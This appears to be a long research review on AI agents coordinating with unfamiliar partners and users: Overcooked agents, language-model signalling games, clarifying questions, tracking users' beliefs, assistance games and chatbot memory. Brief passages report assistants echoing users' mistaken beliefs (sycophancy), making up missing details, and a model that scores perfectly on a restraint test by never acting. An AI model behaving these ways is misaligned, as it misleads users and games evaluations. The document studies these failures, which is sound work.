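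Seventy-three people played a 200-step game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. CECP had significantly higher average scores than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically in the one where they were tested.

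CECP is a single policy, but it responds differently to different partners. The researchers could tell from its internal activity, better than chance, whether a simulated partner was an early, half-trained or fully trained copy, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. When they applied the same method to games with people, the estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience those people reported.

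The agent also acted on this information. In one position, it held an onion near a pot that already contained one, while another pot needed only one more. With a skilled partner, it usually used the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to help fill it. With a weaker partner, it more often went to the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

This complicates the comparison between generic policies and adaptation. Ni and colleagues found that specialists beat a single policy that had settled on a compromise, while CECP is a single policy that learned to adapt. The two studies used different partners and did not test the methods against each other, so they don't show which approach is better. CECP's partner model is also crude. Zhang and colleagues say it captures a partner's broad skill but not their detailed intentions. In a game this short, broad skill may be most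 of what an agent can usefully learn about a partner.

### What a shared score leaves out

Overcooked is scored as if both cooks want to make as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which one doesn't. One kitchen has onions and tomatoes, and tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Fictitious Co-Play's training partners all make onion soup because it earns points faster. When the resulting agent is paired with someone who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, it spoils their soup.

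The paper proposes including training partners with such preferences, even though they score lower. An agent trained this way might leave the tomatoes alone, but the person's preferred way of playing would still score poorly. An AI assistant's users can have the same problem. Someone learning to program may want a hint and the chance to fix the bug themselves, but an evaluation that counts fixed bugs would favour an assistant that takes over.

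The short games also favour generic policies. In the CECP study, each person played 200 steps with an agent and then moved on to the next, so remembering that person for a later game could not help. An agent that needed three games to learn someone's habits would look useless in this test, even if it were the better partner over the next hundred games. Because both cooks see the whole kitchen, an agent also hardly needs to know what its partner believes. Those beliefs would matter if, for example, the partner thought a full pot was empty and kept bringing onions.

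## Language-model agents paired with unfamiliar partners

The Overcooked agents practised extensively in simulation before they played with an unfamiliar partner. A general language model can start from a written description of the game, and it has been trained on a great deal of text about how people cooperate, so it might already be a good generic partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using small games that each isolate one difficulty of working with an unfamiliar partner. In the prompts, they told the models that they would play with independently built partners and should aim for a high score with them.

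### A signal with two meanings

Their most detailed tests use Cat and Dog, the pet-guessing game that illustrated Off-Belief Learning. Bob guesses which animal Alice can see. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them.

Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5 points. If Alice uses the light instead, and Bob reads it as she intends with probability p, the expected score is

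10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only when p is above 0.75, the same threshold the break-even rule for tailoring gives with these payoffs. A stranger is equally likely to read the light either way, so p is about 0.5.

The calculation leaves out Bob's option to quit. By the same formula, he should quit unless he is more than 52.5% sure of his reading. Quitting protects the team from losing 10 points but earns it only half a point, so Alice should still remove the wall.

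### What the models did

When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one meaning of the light and that removing the wall was very safe. It then chose "on" to mean cat, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option. GPT-5.2 wrote that "on" meaning dog was the "natural convention", and it didn't consider quitting.

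Hayler and colleagues also asked each model for a move 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did much better. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they usually quit if the light was their only information. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has roughly 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B.

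More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often concluded that a shared convention existed. Three newer models removed the wall more often at high effort than at low, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
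| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so about 75% of the time.

In another test, the prompt added that the partner was an identical copy of the model. This would help a model that always chose the same convention, since it could signal and expect its copy to understand. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5% of the time, but it turned on the light for both animals. The added information made it play worse because it relied on a convention that it and its copy didn't share.

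Shared language can help strangers coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. Hayler and colleagues saw this when they had models write programs to play games, including a card game with a safe option worth 8 points and two equally good conventions worth 10. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 points because they matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order. The same approach failed in another game, Cat and Dog, because some programs paired cat with "on" as the first item in each list, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so paired cat with "off".

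### Written principles for strangers

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short statement of general principles to include in every agent's prompt. Under the version they wrote themselves, an agent should avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The agent identifies such a convention by checking whether a different signal would have worked equally well, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

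In Cat and Dog, the definition was enough. Four models played one another in every combination of Alice and Bob, and every pairing averaged exactly 5 points, compared with averages from −1 to 7 without the definition. Each pairing played only five games, but the result was the same in all of them. Showing the models examples of good play from three other games worked much less well.

The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. When models played with copies of themselves, the definition reduced serious failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It did little for the programs that models wrote, except in Cat and Dog and one other game. An automatic search found a shorter definition, under which agents should prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several of the partner's possible interpretations. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with the shorter definition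 than with the handwritten one, but neither raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

Such caution can lower scores when the same partners play repeatedly. In a game like Cat and Dog that lasts ten rounds with the same partner, revealing the answer every time earns 50 points. If the players instead gamble on a signal in the first round, with even odds, and learn from the score what it means, they average 0 in that round and can then earn 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Over n rounds, gambling earns 10(n − 1) and playing safe earns 5n, so gambling is better if they will play at least three rounds.

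Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the definition, but both kept choosing the safe option and averaged 50 when they were given it. The rule suits a first meeting, but it stopped them from forming a convention with a partner they would meet again. Hayler and colleagues expect that Off-Belief Learning would have the same problem.

In a different game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The definition raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each player waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved, since waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

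### Partners that can talk

The players in Cat and Dog can't discuss what the light means, but in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models could talk freely while solving a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Each model had a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. Both models had to agree on every move.

The study tested 32 models. Most could solve at least part of a maze alone, even when they had to combine two incomplete maps. Nearly all did worse when two copies of the same model each received one of the maps, so working together added difficulty beyond that of combining the information.

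Some pairs never established what their words meant. In one conversation, one copy of Grok-3 gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mistake wasn't obvious at first.

Results also depended on which model spoke first. Davidson and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, so reaching the goal scored 1. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening messages, o3 tended to define the coordinates, describe its map and ask for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models that then continued without it. The longer the weak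 models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.

Coding agents have had similar trouble. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had to add one feature to a shared program. Pairs succeeded on 25% of tasks, a rate around 50% lower than that of a single agent writing both features.

The Hanabi results are less discouraging about unfamiliar partners. Ramesh and colleagues, whose best models averaged 15 to 18 points out of 25, also tested mixed teams. When the models had to track the game themselves, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Specialized Hanabi agents such as SAD, by contrast, do far worse with strangers than with copies of themselves.

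General models may lose fewer points with unfamiliar partners because they depend less on private conventions, but they also start from lower scores. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced human players at about 18 to 23 points. They also let teams keep their points after running out of lives, which Hayler and colleagues criticize as more lenient than the usual rule. In Hayler and colleagues' small Hanabi game, most failures still came from mismatched conventions. For example, one player assumed every card a hint pointed to was meant to be played, and the other didn't.

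### Noticing that a partner has changed tasks

A language-model agent can also build a partner model as it works. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this in a burrito-making version of Overcooked. A partner in this game might wash plates for a while and then start chopping. An agent that has already decided to chop may carry on even if it has noticed the change.

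Their BayesBeliefAgent uses a language model to choose its own next task and a simpler program to carry it out. A separate calculation estimates what the partner is doing:

P(task | moves) ∝ P(task) × P(move 1 | task) × P(move 2 | task) × …

The starting probabilities come from the tasks the partner has completed so far in the game, with one added to each count. If there are three possible tasks and the partner has washed plates three times and chopped once, washing starts at 4/7, chopping at 2/7 and the third task at 1/7. The agent estimates how likely each of the partner's moves is under each task by considering how it would move if it were doing that task.

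Unlike PLASTIC, the agent also checks before each update how well its current best guess predicted the partner's recent moves. If the combined probability of those moves under the guess is below 0.04, the agent treats the guess as contradicted. It then drops its own task and asks the language model for a new one, but only if the guess had been stable and at least 65% probable and the agent hasn't interrupted itself in the last few steps.

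A good guess can fall below the threshold because the agent multiplies probabilities over as many as ten moves. Ten moves that each had a 70% chance give 0.028, which would count as a contradiction. The agent averaged between 0.3 and 9.3 interruptions per game, so false alarms can't have been very common.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 trained programs that preferred different kinds of work. The table gives average rewards in two kitchens, with GPT-4o as the planner. "Logistics" partners differed in their preferences for plating and washing, and "sourcing" partners differed in which ingredients they preferred to fetch.

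| Kitchen and partners | No partner model | Estimate in the prompt only | Interruptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1080 | 1190 | 1405 | 1533 |
| Open, cooking | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
| Open, sourcing | 1015 | 1110 | 1325 | 1420 |
| Ring, logistics | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, cooking | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, sourcing | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

The full agent beat the version without a partner model in five of these six settings. Rewards varied widely between games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a third kitchen, Forced Coordination, every version had an average reward below 20.

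Most of the benefit seems to come from acting on the estimate of the partner's task at the right moment. ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that doesn't interrupt its tasks in this way, identified the partner's task almost as often as BayesBeliefAgent in the Open kitchen (78% against 79%). But when its estimate was right, ProAgent still chose or continued an unhelpful task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. Replanning every ten steps earned about as much as BayesBeliefAgent with logistics partners in that kitchen, but it interrupted tasks 43 times per game instead of 2.

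GAMMA, which trains one generic policy with many generated partners, scored even higher than BayesBeliefAgent in every case except with the logistics and sourcing partners in the Open kitchen. However, GAMMA had trained for this game, unlike the language model.

### When the partner is a person

Alice has to give up half the prize to make sure Bob understands her. An assistant can usually get the same certainty by asking, and give up much less. If a user wants a table booked for 03/04, the assistant can ask whether that means 3 April or 4 March. With Cat and Dog's payoffs and a 1-point deduction for asking, guessing is better only if the assistant is more than 95% sure.

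An assistant has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. The models in the maze experiments could ask what a pair of coordinates meant, but some didn't. An assistant that reads 03/04 as March 4 may book the wrong day without asking whether the user meant April 3.

Training can improve the questions a model asks its user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from descriptions of photographs and had the small model Qwen3-8B try to recover them by questioning a simulated user. Without asking anything, it recovered 15% of the missing details. With one question per missing detail, it recovered 28% before training and 78% after. The trained model was no better at guessing without questions, so the improvement came from what it asked. When it could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too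 early and recovered less.

The improvement also held with people. Seventy-six participants tried to recreate pictures using an image generator, over 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, they got closer matches while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

People may also be easier for a model to understand than another model in some respects, because models learn from human writing. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, a player shows one of their own cards to hint at a card in the partner's hand. Models that chose each move directly did about as well as people had, and mostly used the same strategies.

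The Bayesian method is harder to transfer to an AI assistant because Goel and colleagues gave their agent a short, fixed list of kitchen tasks, and a user's aims rarely fit such a list. An assistant could still use the method's check for contradictions to decide when to ask what the user wants. For example, if a user starts rewriting a paragraph the assistant is editing, the assistant could stop and ask instead of silently choosing a new plan.

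Asking a clarifying question also settles less than removing the wall. With the wall gone, Bob sees the animal and can't be wrong about it, but a user who answers a question may then trust the assistant on points the answer didn't cover. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 52% of the assistant's faulty answers unchanged when it had asked clarifying questions, and 39% when it hadn't.

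## Assistants that track what a user believes

A clarifying question helps more when a request could mean two things than when it is clear but rests on a mistake. Suppose a user asks an assistant to attach the budget from the Finance folder to an email. On Tuesday a colleague moved the budget to a shared drive and updated it there, leaving an old copy in the folder, but the user missed the message about it.

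The assistant could attach the old copy, but then the recipient would get the wrong figures. It could silently attach the new version, which is probably what the user wants. But the user would still think the budget was in the Finance folder, and might spend tomorrow morning editing the old copy. And if they had wanted the old figures, they wouldn't know to object. Or the assistant could attach the new version and add a sentence saying that the file moved on Tuesday, which would correct the user's belief and give them a chance to object.

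An assistant may not need a user model to do this, since it could find the newer file by searching. Tracking the user's belief is worthwhile only if it helps the user more than checking the facts would.

### Inferring a belief and using it

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 390 test cases in which a user's request follows from a mistaken belief. In the opening example, a program stops with an error about a missing package, so the user asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

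Ruan and colleagues built the cases from existing collections of tasks on software, education, culture and personal preferences. They took the true situation and a user profile from each task. A language model then made up a mistaken belief, something the user had seen, and a request that would make sense to someone with that belief. It also wrote ten turns in which the user acts on the mistake. The models under test get the request, what the user saw, and none, five or all ten of those turns, and must infer the belief and the true situation.

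Ruan and colleagues tested each model in two ways to separate inferring a user's belief from using it. The first test asked for the user's belief, the user's profile and a solution in three unconnected calls. The second used a single prompt that told the model to infer the belief and profile and use them in its solution. Another language model marked the answers against yes-or-no checklists. The table gives average solution scores out of 100 across the four subjects.

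| Model | Solution requested alone | Belief inferred and used | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Every model did better on average when the prompt told it to use the user's belief. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step brought its score to only 26, so extra reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. But the prompt about beliefs also directs the model's attention to the user's assumptions. A prompt that said "check whether this request rests on a mistake" might work just as well without modeling the user.

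The history helped much more than the prompt did, though it also contains evidence about the problem. In one case, a cook tries to make hot pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, and the history shows that the paste repeatedly failed to dissolve. The model InternLM suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix, while GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

Ruan and colleagues also gave the models an accurate account of the user's belief and profile, which generally improved their solutions. When they supplied a belief and profile from an unrelated case instead, every model's average score fell. A wrong user model can therefore be worse than none, much as a wrong partner model badly hurt the planners' performance in Overcooked. The benefit of knowing the user's belief is harder to interpret, because every case contains a mistake and the belief strongly hints at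 where it is. Since there is always a mistake, the benchmark also doesn't penalize a model that always suspects the user is wrong, though users would find such a model exhausting to work with.

Ruan and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B by trial and error, rewarding it for good solutions and for correctly inferring the user's beliefs and profile. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 32 to 41. It also improved on the culture cases, although no training examples came from that subject. Because the training rewarded solutions directly, these gains don't show how much the practice at inferring beliefs contributed.

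The test cases are invented, but the same problem occurs in real conversations. Software experts reviewed 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged the programmer's instructions incomplete or wrong in 47. They attributed 42 of these to the programmer's limited view of the project or to personal preferences and assumptions. The agent followed the flawed instructions literally in 22 conversations. It asked a question but accepted the programmer's mistaken framing in 16, and it found the gap and dealt with it in only nine. All the conversations had more than eight turns, so the sample may overrepresent difficult tasks.

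### Reconstructing what a person has seen

Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, describe a method that infers a person's belief from what they had a chance to observe. Applied to the budget, it would work like this:

1. Record what happened. The budget moved to the shared drive.
2. Work out who could observe it. The colleague saw the move, and the user missed the message.
3. Update the beliefs of those who observed it. The user's belief stays as it was.
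4. Predict what each person will do, given their goal and belief. The user will look in the Finance folder.
5. Update the situation to reflect those actions, and repeat with the next event.

The method can also represent beliefs about beliefs. If the colleague thinks the user read the message, the colleague has no reason to mention the move again. UserHarness answers a multiple-choice question by comparing each option with this record and rejecting any that would require a person to know something they never saw. A language model helps interpret the story and check the reasoning, but it can't freely overrule the result. When Qian and colleagues let models freely overrule it, accuracy fell because many of the conclusions the models rejected were correct.

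With Claude Opus, UserHarness averaged 95.9% on five sets of questions about what characters in stories believe, want or will do. GPT-5.4 scored 72.6% when it answered directly and 95.6% with UserHarness. But a version that used only hand-written rules, with no language model, averaged 75.6%. Qian and colleagues had refined those rules using the test questions, though not the answers. They conclude that some of these question sets may overestimate how well models understand other minds.

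No real users took part, and beliefs are easier to track in the stories than they would be in an office. A story usually specifies who was in the room when an object moved. An assistant would have to work out from calendars or read receipts whether the user had seen the message about the budget, which is less reliable and more intrusive.

### Learning from a teacher that can see the user's state

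An assistant could instead learn from examples how to respond to unspoken beliefs. Such examples are hard to collect because ordinary chat records don't include what the user was thinking. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Mind2Dialogue* by simulating the user.

The simulator starts with a persona and a reason to seek help. Before each message, it updates a hidden record of the user's state, including goals, worries and mood, and writes the message to fit. A teacher model, which can read this record, then writes the reply. The student model trains on the visible conversation and the teacher's reply, and never sees the record. In the ideal case, the student learns

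P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(y | x, s)

where x is the visible conversation, s is the hidden state and y is the reply. The student therefore learns a mixture of the replies that the teacher would give to all the users who might have written those words.

Suppose many simulated users ask whether to accept a job in another city. Based on the conversation alone, there is a 70% chance that a user is worried about money and a 30% chance that the worry is about leaving a parent. The teacher has access to the user's actual worry, so it always addresses the right one. A student that addressed the two worries in the same 70/30 proportions would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas one that always discussed money would be right 70% of the time. Asking the user might be better still, but the teacher has little need to ask, so its replies may include few examples of good questions for the student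 to learn from.

Wang and colleagues trained three small models on 8,244 examples, which included question-and-answer exercises about the simulated users as well as conversations. The table shows the change in the models' scores on independent tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Following a user's preferences in replies | Predicting a character's belief | Predicting a character's action |
|---|---|---|---|
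| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +26.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

OLMo became much better at following preferences but worse at reasoning about beliefs. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama only on the question-and-answer exercises, its average on tests of reasoning about minds rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, but its score for following preferences slipped from 24.5% to 22.7%. Training it on conversations alone raised the preference score to 66.0%. As in BASIS, a model that can describe a user doesn't necessarily help that user better.

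These comparisons don't show how much the students gained from the teacher's access to the hidden state, because any practice with personal conversations might have helped. Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 training conversations, but the trained models did not assist any real users.

### Intervening only when a mistake matters

An assistant that correctly identifies a false belief shouldn't always mention it. If the user in the budget example is busy writing a speech, the assistant can wait to say where the file is. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of restraint with a robot in simulated homes. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. Fetching the apple is closer to silently doing what he meant than to correcting his belief,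 unless he sees where the robot got it.

The MindClaw system keeps one record of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are. When the two differ, a separate step checks whether the difference is stopping the person from finishing their task. The robot chooses an action only after this check.

MindClaw intervened at the right time in about 36% of the scenes where someone needed help, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4. It completed 14% of tasks, compared with 4%. Both left people alone in more than 99% of the scenes where nobody needed help, but a model can get a perfect score on this measure by never doing anything, as one called OneThinker did.

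When Zhang and colleagues removed MindClaw's records, it completed no tasks. But they removed the facts about objects along with the beliefs, so the result doesn't show what the beliefs contributed. Another limitation is that the people in these scenes were simulated.

### Inferring the goal as well

David's belief explains why he is looking in the wrong place, but the robot also has to know that he is looking for an apple. *Assistance games* are a mathematical framework for this problem. The user and the assistant share a reward, but only the user knows at the start what it depends on. The assistant applies Bayes' rule to the user's actions to compute a posterior, the updated probability of each possible goal, much as BayesBeliefAgent estimated which kitchen task its partner was doing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this update depends on the user's whole policy,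 as it does with a hint in Hanabi.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used this framework to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Only the user sees the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list, so a neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position. When the user outlines a foundation, for example, the assistant can infer where to dig. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so if only the immediate score matters, the assistant should place a block when it is more than 50% sure the block is correct.

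AssistanceZero also predicts the user's next actions and plans ahead by simulating how the building might continue. A standard method that learned only from the score did poorly because most of its early guesses were wrong, which taught it to build almost nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their main assistant, AssistanceZero, with a simulated builder based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Working alone, the simulated builder needed 245 actions to place and break blocks. It needed 179 with AssistanceZero and 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

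Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it built a wall too high and the user broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

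So inferring a goal can help real people, at least in a game where the goal is a building and the user can see the plan. In theory, the general problem is hard even when the same user and assistant play many times. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give algorithms whose long-run reward is at least about 63% of the best joint plan's. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The 63% guarantee holds only if the human follows one of the algorithms.

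AssistanceZero didn't have to consider what its users believed, because they could see both the blueprint and the building. In the budget example, the goal depends on the belief. Suppose 90% of people who ask for the budget want the current version and 10% want the old one. Someone who missed the message will ask for the Finance folder either way, so the chance that they want the old version stays at 10%. Now suppose the user read the message, and that people who know about the move and want the current version still name the Finance folder only 5% of the time, out of habit. The chance that this user wants the old version is

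0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

The same words now probably mean the opposite. The assistant can't work out which version to attach by finding the newest file, but it can if it knows whether the user read the message, and so what the user believes.

### Asking or inferring

Inferring what a user believes may seem unnecessary when the assistant could ask. The user knows what they want, and a question lets them decide how much to reveal. Gena warns that a system may attribute beliefs or emotions to people who never expressed them, and lists privacy intrusion and unwarranted confidence among the risks. People may also reasonably dislike an assistant that decides for itself what they think.

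But a user who had to approve every block of a house would be better off building it alone. As in the blood-test example, guessing first can be better when a mistake is easy to fix, and AssistanceZero's users could break a misplaced block. *MindZero* (2026) notes that a helper has to identify the goal early enough to be useful, but that helping with the wrong goal can set the user back.

Language models currently seem more likely to ask too few questions than too many. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten models asked for clarification too rarely, especially later in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a company's operating loss when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. Models often choose one interpretation without mentioning the ambiguity.

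More questions would not fix every false belief, though. If the assistant asks, "Do you mean the budget in the Finance folder?", the user who missed the message will sincerely say yes. Something similar happened in the 16 coding conversations where the agent asked a question within the programmer's mistaken framing. A better question would be, "The budget moved to the shared drive on Tuesday. Should I attach that version?" To ask it, the assistant has to suspect what the user doesn't know. Inference therefore helps the assistant choose the question, even if the user makes the final decision.

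The assistant may also be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that explains why it can't do what the user asked. If it says that a drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its record. Accepting the user's correction works when the user can see the drawer. It would be a bad rule for the budget, where the user's information is out of date, so an assistant needs some idea of which facts its user is in a position to know.

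### Correcting a belief or echoing it

Another BASIS case shows that an accurate user model can lead to a bad answer. A developer's main program connects to a database, but a command-line tool fails with a certificate error. The developer thinks the tool is misreading the file paths and asks the agent to rewrite them. Qwen3-8B identified this belief both before and after its training. Before training, its answer repeated the developer's diagnosis and recommended rewriting the paths. After training, its answer attributed the error to certificate settings that never reached the tool, and recommended passing them on. Ruan and colleagues chose these two answers for their clear contrast, so the example doesn't show how often training has this effect.

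An assistant that tracks a user's belief in order to correct it has to keep that belief separate from its own view of the facts, as MindClaw does with its two records. If the belief replaces the assistant's own view, the assistant repeats it back to the user, which is a form of sycophancy. This is especially dangerous when the belief is stored for later conversations.

One way to tell whether an assistant is tracking a user's belief or echoing it is to change what the user believes while keeping the facts the same. Suppose two people ask where the current budget is, and only one of them thinks it is still in the Finance folder. The assistant should tell both that it is on the shared drive, and may also need to tell the mistaken one that it moved. If the assistant sends that person to the Finance folder, it is echoing the belief.

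## Long-term memory in chatbots and when it helps or intrudes

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If someone tells a chatbot on Monday that they are vegetarian, Monday's conversation leaves no trace in the model that answers them on Thursday. Developers get round this by keeping notes about the user outside the model and adding them to the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. This long-term memory is a user model written in ordinary sentences. (Companies may also train later models on users' chats, but that is a separate process.)

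### How the notes reach the model

Suppose someone writes, "I'm vegetarian and my sister is coming on Friday. What should I cook?" A typical memory system handles this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes notes, such as "User is vegetarian" and "User's sister visits on Friday".
2. The system stores the notes, merges them with older ones and, if it works well, drops or rewords the second one after Friday.
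3. When the user asks something new, the system selects the notes that look relevant. Some systems skip this step and use them all.
4. The system puts the chosen notes into the prompt along with the new question.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, write the result as

input = S + M + q

Here S is the developer's standing instructions, M is the notes, q is the question, and the plus signs join the pieces of text. The model usually has nothing to check M against, so it can't easily spot a wrong note.

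Chatbots often select notes using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The system compares the question's embedding with each note's and keeps the closest matches. "What can I make with chickpeas?" should bring up the note about being vegetarian. "When did vegetarianism become popular in Britain?" should bring it up too, even though it is no use there, because embeddings measure whether two texts share a subject rather than whether the note would help answer the question.

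### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts that ChatGPT saved mainly when users told it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that since April 2025 has read past chats and written notes without being asked. The version released in June 2026 also updates notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

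According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, or select "Don't mention this again". A list of sources may appear under a personalized reply. Both the summary and the list may be incomplete. Someone who wants a generic answer can open a temporary chat and choose the unpersonalized option.

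Claude writes notes during a conversation and files them by topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory is on by default for free and individual paid accounts, and that each project (a workspace for related chats) has a separate memory. On paid plans Claude can also search old conversations. By default it doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can change this, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy, which Claude could then take into account when it suggests recipes.

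Gemini's version can use past chats, the user's instructions and Google apps including Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes it as an optional beta, available in most countries but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, says app connections are off until the user turns them on, and users can regenerate a reply without personalization. He also warns users about "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics.

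### What memory adds

Memory is most obviously useful when a good answer depends on a fact the user has left out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy so that automatic flash metering will work with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT explains how to check whether a camera, housing and flash are compatible. With memory, it names a trigger for the user's Sony camera and Nauticam housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both of the user's flashes. The user could have got the same help by listing their equipment, but memory saves them the trouble. It would help even more if they hadn't realized that the housing mattered.

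OpenAI chose that example to promote the feature. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* also gives the company's test scores for the 2025 and 2026 systems. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters from 52.2% to 75.1%. The newer memory works better than the older one on these tests, but the scores don't measure how much better off a user is with memory than without it.

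*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison of ways to remember a user. It gave models the records of 200 users across social media, chatbots and a calendar, and tested them on tasks such as answering questions, ranking posts and replying to friends. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the records as files, scored 53.7% overall. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores when it read a user's whole history, a short profile it had written itself, or a few facts retrieved by Mem0, a commercial memory system. The last column gives the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per personalized reply.

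| What GPT-5.5 read | Personalized replies | Handling changed preferences | Finding a half-remembered post | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 46.6 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 294,200 |
| Written profile | 57.7 | 79.7 | 6.2 | 3,600 |
| Retrieved facts | 53.7 | 56.9 | 25.7 | 2,400 |

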